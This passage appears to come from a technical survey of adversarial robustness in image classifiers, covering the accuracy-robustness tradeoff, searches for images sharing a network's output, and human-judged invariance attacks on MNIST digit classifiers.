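| Accuracy on the cleaned dataset | 100% | 95.5% |
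| Robust accuracy at radius 0.4 | 100% | 95.5% |
| Robust accuracy at radius 0.99 | 0% | 95.5% |
| Accuracy on uncleaned data (*k* = 100) | 100% | 50.5% |

At radius 0.99, the perfect classifier gets the worst possible score, as it did with parity. The other classifier scores 95.5% and has an obstinate example for every input it gets right. For instance, if *x*₁ = 0.5 and *x*₂ = 1, the attacker lowers *x*₁ to −0.1, which makes the true label negative while the prediction stays positive.

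Tramèr and colleagues give the robust accuracy of the *x*₂ classifier as at least 1 − α/2, which is 95% here. The exact value is slightly higher if all the dataset's labels are correct. But their model reverses each recorded label with a small probability δ, which the bound leaves out. With δ = 1%, the robust accuracy is about 94.5%, just below the stated minimum, though this doesn't affect the argument.

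The remaining *d* features are meant to explain fickle errors. Each is only weakly informative, but a classifier can add them up. With *d* = 10,000, each has a mean of 0.01 or −0.01, so shifting every one by 0.02 makes the total indicate the wrong class. Tramèr and colleagues claim that the most accurate classifier uses these features and is therefore fickle, but this doesn't follow from the model as they define it. The feature *x*₁ reveals *z* exactly, and the labelling mistakes are unrelated to the other features, so the most accurate rule is to use *x*₁ alone. They mention an alternative in which *x*₁ is hard to learn, which would explain why a classifier might use the weak features. The argument about obstinate errors holds in both versions.

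### Whether the definition creates the tradeoff

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019) argue in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* that the supposed tradeoff between accuracy and robustness comes from an inexact definition. They say a classifier should not be penalized for changing its prediction when an alteration changes the true label.

Their definition, for two classes, uses a *base classifier* *g* as the oracle, which for images would be human vision. A perturbation within the budget is adversarial for *f* only if *f* agreed with *g* on the original input, *g* gives the same answer before and after, and *f* changes its answer. The adversarial risk, *R*adv, is the share of inputs for which such a perturbation exists. Training then minimizes *R* + λ*R*adv, where *R* is the ordinary error rate and λ is a weight of zero or more.

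They prove that if *g* is a *Bayes optimal* classifier, meaning one with the lowest possible error rate, every classifier that minimizes this sum is also Bayes optimal. Such a *g* has the lowest possible *R*, and its *R*adv is zero because an attacker can't make *g* change its answer while *g* keeps its answer the same. No classifier can do better on either term, so any classifier that ties with *g* on the sum must also have the lowest possible *R*.

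The theorem has several conditions:

- The base classifier has to be Bayes optimal. If it isn't, the first term favours the most accurate classifier and the second favours *g*, so there is a tradeoff again.
- The minimization covers all measurable functions and uses the true data distribution. A real network learning from a finite dataset has neither advantage.
- If training minimizes the logistic loss, a smooth substitute for counting errors, the probability of each label must also stay at least some fixed amount away from 50% for almost every input.

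Suggala and colleagues then study the usual definition, which keeps the original label throughout the ball. There is still no tradeoff under their *margin condition*, which requires some Bayes optimal classifier to give a constant answer within ε of almost every input. If the condition fails, a large enough λ makes the minimizers less accurate than a Bayes optimal classifier.

Suggala and colleagues illustrate this with two squares with sides of length 2, separated by a gap of width 2. Points in the right-hand square are positive with probability 0.7, and those in the left-hand square are negative with probability 0.7, so no classifier can have an error rate below 30%. A boundary down the middle of the gap achieves that rate and is at least 1 away from every data point. They trained linear classifiers on 100,000 samples with the usual definition. The error rate stayed at 30% for ℓ∞ budgets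 up to 1, and rose for larger budgets when λ was large.

An accurate classifier isn't necessarily robust, even when accuracy and robustness are compatible. Suggala and colleagues construct a linear classifier that puts tiny weights on many irrelevant features. Its error rate is within 2 percentage points of the optimum, but an attacker can fool it on at least 95% of inputs without changing the base classifier's answer.

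However, their definition of adversarial risk doesn't include obstinate examples. A constant classifier has an *R*adv of zero and is penalized only for its ordinary errors. In the artificial task above, if the labels are all correct, the *x*₁ classifier gets a combined score of 0 and the *x*₂ classifier gets about 0.045, so the score ranks them correctly even at radius 0.99. But the difference comes entirely from the 4.5% of inputs where the two features disagree. If α were 0, the features would never disagree and the two classifiers would tie, although an attacker could still produce an obstinate example from every input to the *x*₂ classifier. The theorem therefore shows that accuracy is compatible with resistance to fickle attacks, but it doesn't establish whether a classifier can resist both kinds of attack.

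Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, also attribute the tradeoff to the definition of robust error, but their replacement does count obstinate errors. The usual robust error compares the classifier's label probabilities at *x′* with the true probabilities at *x*. Their version, SCORE, compares the two at *x′*. A classifier that outputs the true probabilities therefore has zero error under SCORE, whereas under the usual definition it generally doesn't even have the lowest possible error, which Pang and colleagues call a paradox.

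If the comparison uses a proper distance between probabilities, the two errors satisfy

|*R*usual − *C*| ≤ *R*SCORE ≤ *R*usual + *C*

where *C* measures how much the true probabilities change within the allowed set around an input, taking the largest change for each input and averaging. If they don't change at all, *C* is 0 and the two errors are equal. But suppose *C* is 0.12 and training reduces the usual error to 0.02. SCORE must then be at least 0.10. Pang and colleagues observed this in a one-dimensional demonstration where *C* was about 0.12. Both errors fell for roughly the first 100 training steps. Once the usual error dropped below *C*, it kept falling while SCORE began to rise. This is the radius dilemma again, in a form that allows for degrees of uncertainty about the label.

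### How far apart the classes are

Whether accuracy and the usual kind of robustness conflict therefore depends on whether the best classifier is constant within the radius. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) proves that when it is, ordinary and robust training lead to the same classifier given unlimited data. Chowdhury and Urner show that the lowest possible robust error equals the lowest possible ordinary error if and only if some Bayes optimal classifier has no data within *r* of its boundary.

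They also prove a version that allows some data near the boundary. If 2% of the data lies within *r* of the boundary of a suitable Bayes optimal classifier, that classifier's robust error and the most robust classifier's ordinary error are each within 2 percentage points of the best possible. But if the radius is even slightly too large, the two classifiers can disagree on half of all inputs. This result supports their proposal to let the radius vary with the input, which they make again in *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2022).

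Several papers examine whether real data meets the condition. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports that the classes in four image datasets are much further apart than the usual perturbation budgets. If all classes are at least 2*r* apart, a classifier can give each point the label of the nearest class, and no move shorter than *r* will change the label of a data point. An accurate and robust classifier therefore exists.

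Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, calculate the lowest robust error any two-class classifier could achieve. As with Goodfellow's 4 and 9, no classifier can be robustly correct on two differently labelled inputs within 2*r* of each other. The calculation amounts to pairing up as many such inputs as possible. Pydi and Jog found non-zero minimum errors on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two other image datasets. This doesn't have to contradict the separation result, because the minimum for a finite dataset is zero at small budgets and becomes positive once *r* reaches half the distance between the closest two differently labelled inputs.

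*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* estimates an upper limit of 67.49% for certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 62.84% for the best method in 2023. It argues that requiring robustness is like blurring each class over the allowed neighbourhood, which makes the classes overlap more. The limit depends on an estimate of the distribution behind the dataset, including uncertainty about the labels, so it is less reliable than measurements of the gaps between actual images. But those gaps could shrink in a larger dataset.

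When the classes do overlap, the conflict can remain whatever the training method or amount of data. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) studies classes that follow normal distributions and counts the original label as correct throughout the ball. With two equally common classes, the most accurate classifier is also the most robust. When the classes are not equally common, generally no classifier is best at both. In one example, three classes lie along a line and make up 35%, 30% and 35% of the data. The most accurate classifier assigns an interval in the middle to the middle class. A classifier that never outputs the middle class has a lower robust error. It is wrong about every input from that class, but an attacker can change its prediction near only one boundary instead of two.

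*A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) shows that equally robust optimal classifiers can differ in accuracy, so choosing carefully among them may reduce the accuracy lost to robustness. But even if a robust and accurate classifier exists, a learner may not be able to find it from data (*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, 2024).

These separation results all concern the dataset's own labels, and a large gap between classes in a dataset doesn't mean that the true label stays the same across the gap. In the artificial task with α = 0, for example, the two classes are at least 2 apart because *x*₂ is always 1 in one and −1 in the other. A radius of 0.99 therefore passes the separation test, and the *x*₂ classifier achieves perfect accuracy and perfect robust accuracy. But the true label is only guaranteed to stay the same for changes smaller than 0.5,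 so the gap that makes accuracy compatible with robustness also allows an obstinate classifier to get a perfect score.

### Which tradeoff is unavoidable

If the radius exceeds ε\*(*x*), a classifier can't both pass the robustness test at *x* and be right throughout the ball around *x*. If it gives the original label everywhere in the ball, it must have an obstinate example there. More data, a larger network or better training can't remove this conflict. Lowering the radius removes it at *x*, but if the distance is misaligned, some label-preserving changes will then fall outside the ball.

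A classifier does not have to trade one error for the other when the true labels define what counts as an error. The oracle's labelling function is neither fickle nor obstinate at any radius, and an imperfect classifier can reduce both errors. For example, the classifier that ignores ten dimensions would do so if it used them.

The mathematics doesn't explain one experimental result. On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues found that training with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 made a classifier more obstinate than an undefended one on changes of 0.3 or more. Those changes lie outside the ball used in training, so the radius argument doesn't imply that the classifier will get them wrong. If robust training makes classifiers more obstinate at that distance, the cause must be something about the features they learn.

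## Searches for different images that give the same output

The *pre-image* of an output is the set of all inputs for which a network gives that output. If a pre-image contains inputs with different true labels, the network must be wrong about some of them. Researchers have therefore looked for obstinate errors by exploring pre-images.

What a pre-image contains depends on which output one means. An image classifier is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list at an internal layer is the image's internal code at that layer. The last layer gives one score per class, and the prediction is the class with the highest score. Jacobsen and colleagues distinguish the images that share a given image's internal code, the images that share all its class scores, and the images that share only its predicted class. The same code leads to the same scores and the same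 scores lead to the same prediction, so each of these sets lies inside the next. (The paper prints the last inclusion the wrong way round.)

All of these sets can be enormous. Classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, typically take in 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, which is 150,528 numbers, and give 1,000 scores. If such a network were linear, an image could change in at least 149,528 independent directions without affecting any score. A classifier should ignore some changes, such as whether a goose is on grass or gravel, but it is at fault if it gives the same output for a goose and a dog.

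### Swapping the part the classifier ignores

Ordinary networks discard information at many layers, which makes it hard to compute their pre-images. Jacobsen and colleagues built a network that discards nothing until the very end. Its final code has as many numbers as the image, and each code corresponds to exactly one image. For ImageNet, 1,000 of these numbers serve as the class scores and the classifier ignores the remainder. The attack has four steps:

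1. Run image A through the network and keep its class scores.
2. Run image B, from a different class, through the network and keep its remainder.
3. Join A's scores to B's remainder.
4. Run the network backwards to get the one image with this combined code.

The new image looks like B, but all 1,000 of its class scores, and therefore its class probabilities, are exactly the same as A's. The attack also works on MNIST, which has ten classes. The network is not unusually weak, with an ImageNet error rate of 29.5%, compared with 30.4% for ResNet-18 and 24.7% for ResNet-50, two common networks.

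The new image looks like B because the remainder contains most of what people can see, including the object itself. When Jacobsen and colleagues trained a second classifier on the remainder alone, it misclassified 0.34% of MNIST test digits, compared with 0.39% for the class scores. The final code therefore contains two nearly complete records of which digit the image shows, and the original classifier uses only one of them. Ordinary training rewards only correct scores, so it doesn't penalize this duplication. Jacobsen and colleagues propose a training loss, independence cross-entropy, that does. This network still has the information needed to tell the two images apart, and a classifier that also took the remainder as input could use it.

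An ordinary ResNet-152 can't run backwards, so the researchers used gradients to adjust one image's pixels until the network's 1,000 scores for it were close to those for another image. They ran 3,000 steps and set no limit on how far the pixels could move. The scores match only approximately, but the same failure occurs, so it isn't limited to invertible networks.

Jacobsen and colleagues say they can do this to "almost any image". They support this with sample images, some of which have coloured artefacts. The samples are convincing, but without a count of how often people agree on the new label, they don't establish a success rate.

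### Why the same label is weak evidence

None of these attacks limits the distance between image A and the result, so a matching label alone shows only that the classifier makes mistakes, which is already clear from its error rate. ResNet-50 misclassifies about 12,000 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. If a matching label were enough, any photograph of a terrier that it labels as a goose would count as an obstinate example.

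Identical scores are much stronger evidence than a shared label. A terrier misclassified as a goose might have received 40% for goose and 38% for terrier, which is a near miss. If an image gets exactly the same scores as a real goose, no check on the scores can tell the two apart. Identical codes at an internal layer are stronger evidence still, because the later layers receive only those codes and could not distinguish the images even if they were retrained.

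### Copying another image's internal code

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, searched for matching internal codes under a tight limit. They took a source image *s* and a guide image *g*, and looked for an altered image *x′* that solves

minimize ‖φ(*x′*) − φ(*g*)‖², with no pixel of *x′* more than δ from *s*

where φ is the code at a chosen layer. They usually set δ to 10 on the 0–255 scale of pixel brightness, which leaves the altered image looking like the source. They call the results *feature adversaries*.

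On 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs, the network CaffeNet never gave the altered image the source's label, and it gave the guide's label in 95% of cases, even though the attack had not used labels. In 71% of cases, the codes of the altered image and the guide also had the same three nearest neighbours among the codes of training images.

A feature adversary is obstinate relative to the guide. But the attacker made it by changing the source by at most 10/255 per pixel, so it is also a fickle example with a small ℓ∞ budget. The same is true of the ResNet-152 attack, apart from the budget, whenever the final image still looks like the one it started from. So these experiments show that a fickle attack can change much more than the label, since it can make the internal code of a car resemble that of a dog, but they don't uncover a separate set of errors.

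The structure of the network, more than its training, may make such collisions easy. Sabour and colleagues repeated the attack on an untrained CaffeNet with random weights. With δ = 10, the attack on a late layer of the trained network reduced the distance between the source's code and the guide's to 12% of its original value. It also reduced the distance to 12% with one kind of random weights, and to 26% with another. The attack was less reliable on handwritten digits, where it sometimes needed changes large enough to leave visible traces of the guide.

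### From a goose to a terrier

In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) asked whether such images are connected to the real examples of the class. Their method, *level set traversal*, starts with a source image, such as a goose, and changes it towards a target image, such as a Scottish terrier, while keeping the network's confidence in "goose" almost constant.

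At each step, the method computes the difference Δ between the target and the current image, and the gradient *g*, the direction in which the loss for "goose" rises fastest. It removes the part of Δ that lies along *g* and moves a fraction η of what is left:

step = η(Δ − (Δ·*g* / ‖*g*‖²) *g*)

In two dimensions, if the target lies at (3, 4) from the current image and the confidence changes only horizontally, the method drops the 3 and moves towards (0, 4), ending up 3 units from the target. An ImageNet image has 150,528 dimensions, so giving up one direction restricts the method very little, and it can get much closer to the target. A small adjustment at each step restores any confidence lost because the gradient changes along the way.

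For an ordinary ResNet-50, the final image was nearly identical to the terrier, but the network still classified it as a goose with very high confidence, so it is another fickle example relative to the terrier. Balasubramanian and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 1,000 source images and five targets for each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical pixel difference between the final image and the target was 0.008 and the largest was 0.046, or about 12/255.

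Level set traversal also finds a path from the source to the final image along which the network stays confident in the source class. Balasubramanian and colleagues measured this confidence along a straight line between the two images, and it averaged 0.96. When they instead used a standard attack to make an image of another class look like a goose to the network, confidence fell to nearly zero partway along the line to a real goose. The standard attack reaches a separate region of "goose" images, whereas level set traversal stays in the region that contains the real ones. High-confidence lines extend from each source towards images of every class they tried, which they describe as a star-like shape.

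The path also produces an obstinate error that doesn't depend on an existing mistake by the network. It starts with a correctly classified image of a goose and ends with an image of a terrier, and the network classifies every image along it as a goose. Somewhere along the path, people would stop seeing a goose. Balasubramanian and colleagues don't know where, because they judged only the endpoints, by eye and with measures of image similarity.

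### Images that may belong to no class

The searches above start from a photograph or use the code of one, so their results look recognizable. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) started from random noise. They adjusted the noise until the network's internal code for it at a chosen layer closely matched the code for a natural image. They call the result a *model metamer*, after metamers, which are physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart. They also required the network to give the metamer the same label as the natural image.

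People then sorted the images into 16 categories. For ten networks, people recognized metamers less often as the matched layer got deeper, and at the deepest layers they did little better than the 6% expected from guessing. Many of these metamers looked like noise. Two speech-recognition networks gave a similar result when people tried to identify words in synthetic sounds. People were also more likely to recognize a metamer if other networks recognized it, which suggests that much of what a network ignores is peculiar to that network.

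These data are better evidence of the true label than the earlier searches provide, but they don't show that the label changed from one real class to another. People had to choose one of the 16 categories even if they recognized nothing. At the deepest layers, Feather and colleagues found no reliable pattern in which wrong category people chose, as one would expect if the images showed nothing in particular. Most late metamers probably belong to no class and so aren't obstinate examples.

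Metamers test whether people notice differences that a network misses. For the opposite comparison, *MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how far an image can change before people notice.

The attack in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) adjusts an image's pixels so that the network continues to give the original label, while keeping the altered image at least a certain ℓ2 distance from the original. Attacks usually set a maximum distance instead. The main test used a ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. A pilot study with five people gave them a "cannot tell" option and also included images with random noise of the same size.

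| Size of change (ℓ2) | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network gives the original label | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| People give the original label | 85% | 88% | 63% | 37% | 9% | 8% |
| People answer "cannot tell" | 7% | 0% | 11% | 37% | 78% | 83% |
| People give the original label, random noise | 85% | 81% | 50% | 44% | 8% | 5% |

The gap at the largest sizes is too big to be an accident of the small sample, but the figures are rough, since the 8% is one answer out of twelve. People did about as badly with random noise, so the size of the change alone may explain why they couldn't recognize the images. Unusually, the network remained almost completely confident.

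Borji uses the corrupted-instance definition, describing the network's predictions as correct because they match the original labels. If people decide the true label, most of the heavily altered images have none, and the network's answer is neither right nor an obstinate error. The best response would be to refuse to classify them. Detectors based on the network's confidence flagged none of these images. A detector based on internal codes flagged all of them, but it flagged none after Borji changed the attack to also keep the code close to normal.

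The network may have classified other images in the study correctly. On MNIST, a second network still classified 94% of the most heavily altered digits as the original digit, so people could probably read many of them too. On CIFAR-10, the attack still succeeded every time on an adversarially trained network with 45% robust accuracy against small changes, but there was little reason to expect such training to help with changes this large.

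### Why robust networks do better on internal codes

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, found that robust networks have fewer collisions between internal codes than standard networks. One might expect more collisions, because Tramèr and colleagues found that robust training makes digit classifiers more obstinate.

They compared ordinary ResNet-50 networks with adversarially trained, or robust, ones, using the code at the last layer before the class scores. As in the feature-adversary attack, they adjusted a source image to match a target's code, but at first they didn't limit the change. The result usually still looked like the source with an ordinary network, but looked like the target with a robust one. They then limited the ℓ2 size of the change. With the ordinary network, the adjusted image could match the target's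 code while staying close to the source. With the robust network, it couldn't match the code closely until the allowed change was much larger than the budget used in training.

A failed search doesn't prove that no collision exists, since gradient descent could have missed one. But human judgements are consistent with the failed searches. Feather and colleagues found that people recognized the metamers of adversarially trained networks more often than those of ordinary networks, though never as often as natural images.

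*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) introduces *Stretch-and-Squeeze*, a search method that needs no gradients. An evolutionary algorithm adjusts the input to an image generator. It keeps variants that move far from a reference image at one layer (stretch) but barely change the activation of a chosen unit later in the network, such as the score for "cup" (squeeze). Swapping the two goals makes the method search for fickle examples.

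The kind of change depended on which layer Tausani and colleagues stretched. Stretching the pixels mostly altered brightness and contrast, a middle layer altered texture, and a deep layer altered pose. A cup in a different pose is still a cup, so a classifier should ignore some of the changes the method finds. They asked 25 people to sort the images into 12 classes. People recognized the robust network's images more often overall, but this advantage shrank at deeper layers, where the robust network's images became harder to recognize and the ordinary network's became easier. The outputs also match less closely than in the other searches. When they stretched the pixels for a robust network, the chosen score fell by 34% on average.

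Even if robust networks have fewer collisions, they can make more obstinate decisions. Suppose the last internal code of a digit classifier has two numbers, one for evidence of a 3 and one for evidence of a 5, and the larger number determines the prediction. An ordinary-looking 3 has the code (9, 1) and an ordinary-looking 5 has (1, 9). An attacker redraws the 3 just enough that people read it as a 5, and the code moves to (6, 5). The original and redrawn images have clearly different codes, so there is no collision, but the prediction is still 3 because 6 is larger than 5. To reach (1, 9), the attacker would have to make the image look much more like an ordinary 5, which is the behaviour Engstrom and colleagues observed.

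Robust training can shrink the set of images that share a code while enlarging the set that share a prediction. Tramèr and colleagues similarly note that their radius argument applies only to the final decision, not to the internal layers.

The level set experiments suggest that both can happen on photographs too. Balasubramanian and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained against ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255. The method could still turn a source image into a close copy of almost any target without lowering the network's confidence in the source's class. The copies were less exact, though, and sometimes showed traces of the source. Preserving the confidence is much easier than matching a whole code, because the confidence is a single number.

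They also measured confidence across triangles, each with a source image at one corner and two of its final images at the others. The robust ResNet-50's average confidence in the source class was 0.83, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary one, even though it was less confident about the source itself. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes networks more under-sensitive. The result for DeiT-S, which has a different design, is less clear. Its average was 0.59 with adversarial training and 0.68 without, but its confidence in the source was also lower with adversarial training. Most points inside these triangles are blends of three photographs, and people might not assign a blend to any class, so high confidence there is weaker evidence of obstinate errors than high confidence at the two corners that look like the targets.

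## Attacks on digit classifiers judged by people

To find obstinate errors within a perturbation budget, an experimenter must make small changes to an image and ask people what the changed image shows. Jacobsen and colleagues did this with MNIST in a 2019 workshop paper, and the same five researchers expanded the study a year later in Tramèr et al. (2020). They chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which classifiers could withstand fairly large changes. On harder datasets, no classifier kept its prediction constant over a wide enough range of changes to reveal the problem.

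### Rounding every pixel

The simplest obstinate examples on MNIST can be made without a search. Nearly all MNIST pixels are close to 0 (black) or 1 (white), so a classifier can first round each pixel to 0 or 1 and lose little accuracy. This removes most changes of less than 0.5. Schott, Rauber and colleagues measured how much rounding helps against fickle attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018). Robust accuracy was 0% for an ordinary network, 64% for a network with rounding and 88% for the leading adversarially trained network of the time.

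Rounding also makes the classifier obstinate. Jacobsen and colleagues show an image of a 1 and an image of a 4 that become identical once the classifier rounds them. An attacker could make such a pair by taking a white 1 and drawing the missing strokes of a 4 in grey with a brightness of 0.49. People see a 4 with some faint strokes. The classifier rounds the grey to black and is left with the original 1, so training its later layers better can't help.

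### Turning one digit into another

Most classifiers don't round their inputs, so the researchers also needed a more general attack. Their attack searches for a small change that alters what people see, without using the classifier. The researchers then run every classifier on the same images. They did this mainly to save labour, because an attack tailored to each classifier would need new human judgements each time.

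The ℓ0 version, which tries to change as few pixels as possible, has six steps:

1. Take a test image, such as an 8, and collect the training images of all other digits, leaving out the 20% that look least typical.
2. Rotate these images by up to 20 degrees, shift them by up to 6 pixels, shear them by up to 20% and resize them by up to 50%. A 3 should still look like a 3 afterwards.
3. Find the transformed image that is closest to the 8. Suppose it is a 3.
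4. Mark every pixel where the two images differ by more than 0.5, and group the marked pixels into clusters.
5. Apply every possible combination of clusters to the 8. Three clusters give eight combinations, including the one that changes nothing.
6. Score how plausible each result is as a digit, using a network that has learned to generate images of each class. The aim is to find the fewest clusters that change the digit.

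In the paper's example of an 8 and a 3, one cluster was enough, and another would only have added pixels to the bottom of the 3. Dropping unnecessary clusters halved the number of changed pixels on average, and the successful examples changed about 26 of the 784 pixels.

The simpler ℓ∞ version finds a similar training image of a suitable digit (for a 1, always a 7 or a 4) and moves every pixel towards it by at most ε. When ε is 0.3, a black pixel can only brighten to 0.3 and a white one can only fade to 0.7, so the old digit stays much brighter than the new one. When ε is 0.4, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, so people are more likely to see the new digit.

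One of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand, changing whatever pixels they thought would turn the digit into a different one. The image editor they used enforced the budget.

### Forty judges

Tramèr and colleagues asked 40 people to classify 100 digits each, of which half were unaltered MNIST images and half came from the attacks. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the people who judged the image agreed on a label other than the original. People were unanimous on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and over 90% agreed on each of the other two.

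| Attack | Images whose label changed |
|---|---|
| ℓ0, automated | 55% |
| ℓ∞ up to 0.3, automated | 21% |
| ℓ∞ up to 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ up to 0.4, automated | 37% |
| ℓ∞ up to 0.4, by hand | 88% |

With a budget of 0.4, the automated attack misses most of the digits that a person can change. A person may also miss some, so even 88% may underestimate the share of digits that an attacker can change at that budget.

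The automated rates may be slightly too high under the 70% rule. For the ℓ0 attack, Tramèr and colleagues report 55 images with a new label, 34 with the original label and 18 without agreement, a total of 107 instead of 100. The 2019 paper gives 48, 34 and 18 in its text but 55% in its table. For the ℓ∞ attack at 0.3, its text gives 14 changed labels and its table gives 21%. The 55 and 21 probably include images whose most common label was new but had less than 70% support. The researchers used this looser rule to choose images for testing the classifiers.

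Each image also received few votes. Forty people judged 50 altered digits each, which gave 2,000 judgements for 300 automated images and at least 50 hand-made ones. On average, fewer than six people judged each altered digit. That is probably enough to recognize a clear 5, but not to measure how ambiguous an image is.

### Agreement between classifiers and people

Tramèr and colleagues then ran six classifiers on the automated images whose labels had changed, and counted how often each classifier gave the new label. One was an undefended ResNet-18. The other five had defences against fickle attacks:

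- **ℓ∞ PGD** and **ℓ2 PGD** are adversarially trained networks. Their training used projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps where the fast gradient sign method takes one. The budgets were 0.3 in ℓ∞ and 2 in ℓ2.
- **ABS**, short for "analysis by synthesis", is the defence that Schott and colleagues proposed. It learns a separate model of what each digit looks like and picks the digit whose model best accounts for the image.
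- **Binary-ABS** is the same system with rounding added.
- **ℓ0 Sparse** uses a Fourier transform to resist changes to a small number of pixels.

All six classifiers agreed with people on 99% of unaltered digits. The table gives two scores for each kind of change. Robust accuracy measures how well a classifier resists fickle attacks, judged against the original labels. Agreement is the share of successfully altered digits to which the classifier and people gave the same label. For ℓ0, the fickle attack could change up to 25 pixels.

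| Classifier | ℓ0: robust accuracy | ℓ0: agreement | ℓ∞ 0.3: robust accuracy | ℓ∞ 0.3: agreement | ℓ∞ 0.4: robust accuracy | ℓ∞ 0.4: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 80% | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| ℓ0 Sparse | 45% | 38% | 8% | 19%* | 0% | 27%* |
| Binary-ABS | 63% | 47% | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |
| ABS | 43% | 58% | 8% | 14% | 0% | 18% |
| ℓ∞ PGD | 0% | 56%* | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16%* |
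| ℓ2 PGD | 40% | 27%* | 1% | 5%* | 0% | 19%* |

An asterisk means the changes fall outside the budget the defence was meant to handle. For example, turning 25 black pixels white is an ℓ2 change of 5, and ℓ2 PGD was trained only against changes of up to 2. Tramèr and colleagues say these entries shouldn't count as attacks on the defence, even though the classifier's answers are still wrong.

Every defended classifier agreed with people less often than the undefended one did. The contrast was greatest for ℓ∞ changes of 0.3, where the two classifiers with high robust accuracy, Binary-ABS and ℓ∞ PGD, never gave the new label. At 0.4, Binary-ABS had a robust accuracy of 60% when scored against the original labels, but it agreed with people on only 8% of the digits that really changed.

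Among the defended classifiers, robust accuracy is less closely related to obstinacy. ABS is slightly more robust than ℓ2 PGD to ℓ0 changes, yet it agrees with people more than twice as often. ℓ∞ PGD has no robustness to ℓ0 changes, but it still agrees with people less often than the undefended network.

Agreement is lower at 0.3 than at 0.4 for every classifier because these scores include only successful attacks. The smaller budget produces fewer obstinate examples, but they are harder because the classifier is less likely to react to a smaller change that alters the label.

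These percentages come from few images. They are consistent with totals of 55 images for ℓ0, 21 for ℓ∞ at 0.3 and 37 for ℓ∞ at 0.4. For ℓ∞ at 0.3, the undefended network therefore got 7 images right, ABS got 3 and ℓ∞ PGD got none. The difference between 7 and 3 could easily be due to chance. The ℓ0 results are more reliable, with 44 correct answers for the undefended network and between 15 and 32 for the others.

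The choice of undefended network also matters. The one in the 2019 paper agreed with people on only 54% of the ℓ0 images and none of the ℓ∞ images, and compared with it, ABS and ℓ∞ PGD don't look unusually obstinate. The ResNet-18 in the 2020 paper agreed with people much more often, which is why the defences look so much worse in the later results. A fairer test would compare the same network with and without a defence. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (Rauter, Nocker and colleagues, 2023) did this with hand-made digits from the 2020 study. Adversarial training lowered agreement from 80.0% to 57.9%, which supports the original conclusion.

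Some disagreements in the 2020 table may not be obstinate errors, because the classifier may have switched to a third digit instead of keeping the original label. In the 2019 paper, every wrong answer was the original label.

### A correct proof and wrong answers

The certified classifier is a stronger test because its defence comes with a proof. It comes from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019). The proof relies on *interval bound propagation*, which replaces each pixel with the range of values an attacker could give it and calculates the resulting range at every later step. With a budget of 0.4, for instance, a pixel *a* of 0.5 becomes the range 0.1 to 0.9, and a pixel *b* of 0.6 becomes 0.2 to 1.0. If the network computes 2*a* − *b*, the result must lie between −0.8 and 1.6.

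The last step gives a lower bound on the difference between the original digit's score and each other digit's score. If all these bounds are above zero, no change within the budget can alter the prediction. The ranges are often wider than necessary, so the method can fail to certify an image that is safe from fickle attacks, but it never certifies one that is vulnerable to them. Zhang and colleagues add a second, tighter bound during training to help produce a network whose predictions can be certified.

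Their best result at 0.4 was a *verified error* of 12.06%, the share of test images for which the network's prediction was not certified as correct and constant. A PGD attack caused errors on 9.47% of the images. The network's robust accuracy, judged by the original labels, is therefore between 87.94% and 90.53%, which is an unusually precise estimate. Its error rate on unaltered digits was 2.17%.

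Tramèr and colleagues ran Zhang and colleagues' pre-trained classifier on all 100 automated images at 0.4, including those that people still gave the original label. The classifier gave the original label 96% of the time, but its labels matched people's on only 63% of the images. (The paper's introduction gives 60%.) On the 50 hand-made images, its labels matched people's 12% of the time, about as often as random guesses would.

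Much of the difference between the certified classifier's scores of 63% on the automated images and 12% on the hand-made ones comes from the attacks. People gave new labels to 37% of the automated images and 88% of the hand-made ones, so a program that always repeated the original label would also score about 63% and 12%. The certified classifier behaved almost exactly like that program. It departed from the original label on only 4 automated images, so it matched people's new labels on at most 4 of the 37 that had changed, or 11%. The undefended network matched them on 51%. The paper gives no score for the undefended network on the hand-made images, which makes the 12% harder to interpret.

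The proof concerns only the classifier's output and the original label, so none of this reveals a mistake in it. The certificate would guarantee correct answers only if every allowed change preserved the true label, but the 40 judges showed that some changes of up to 0.4 alter it.

If an attacker changes a certified digit within the budget so that people give it a new label, the classifier keeps the old label and makes an obstinate error. If the classifier has certificates for 87% of digits and an attacker can change the label people give to 88%, at least 75% of digits have an obstinate example within the budget. This figure is rough because the 88% comes from only 50 images.

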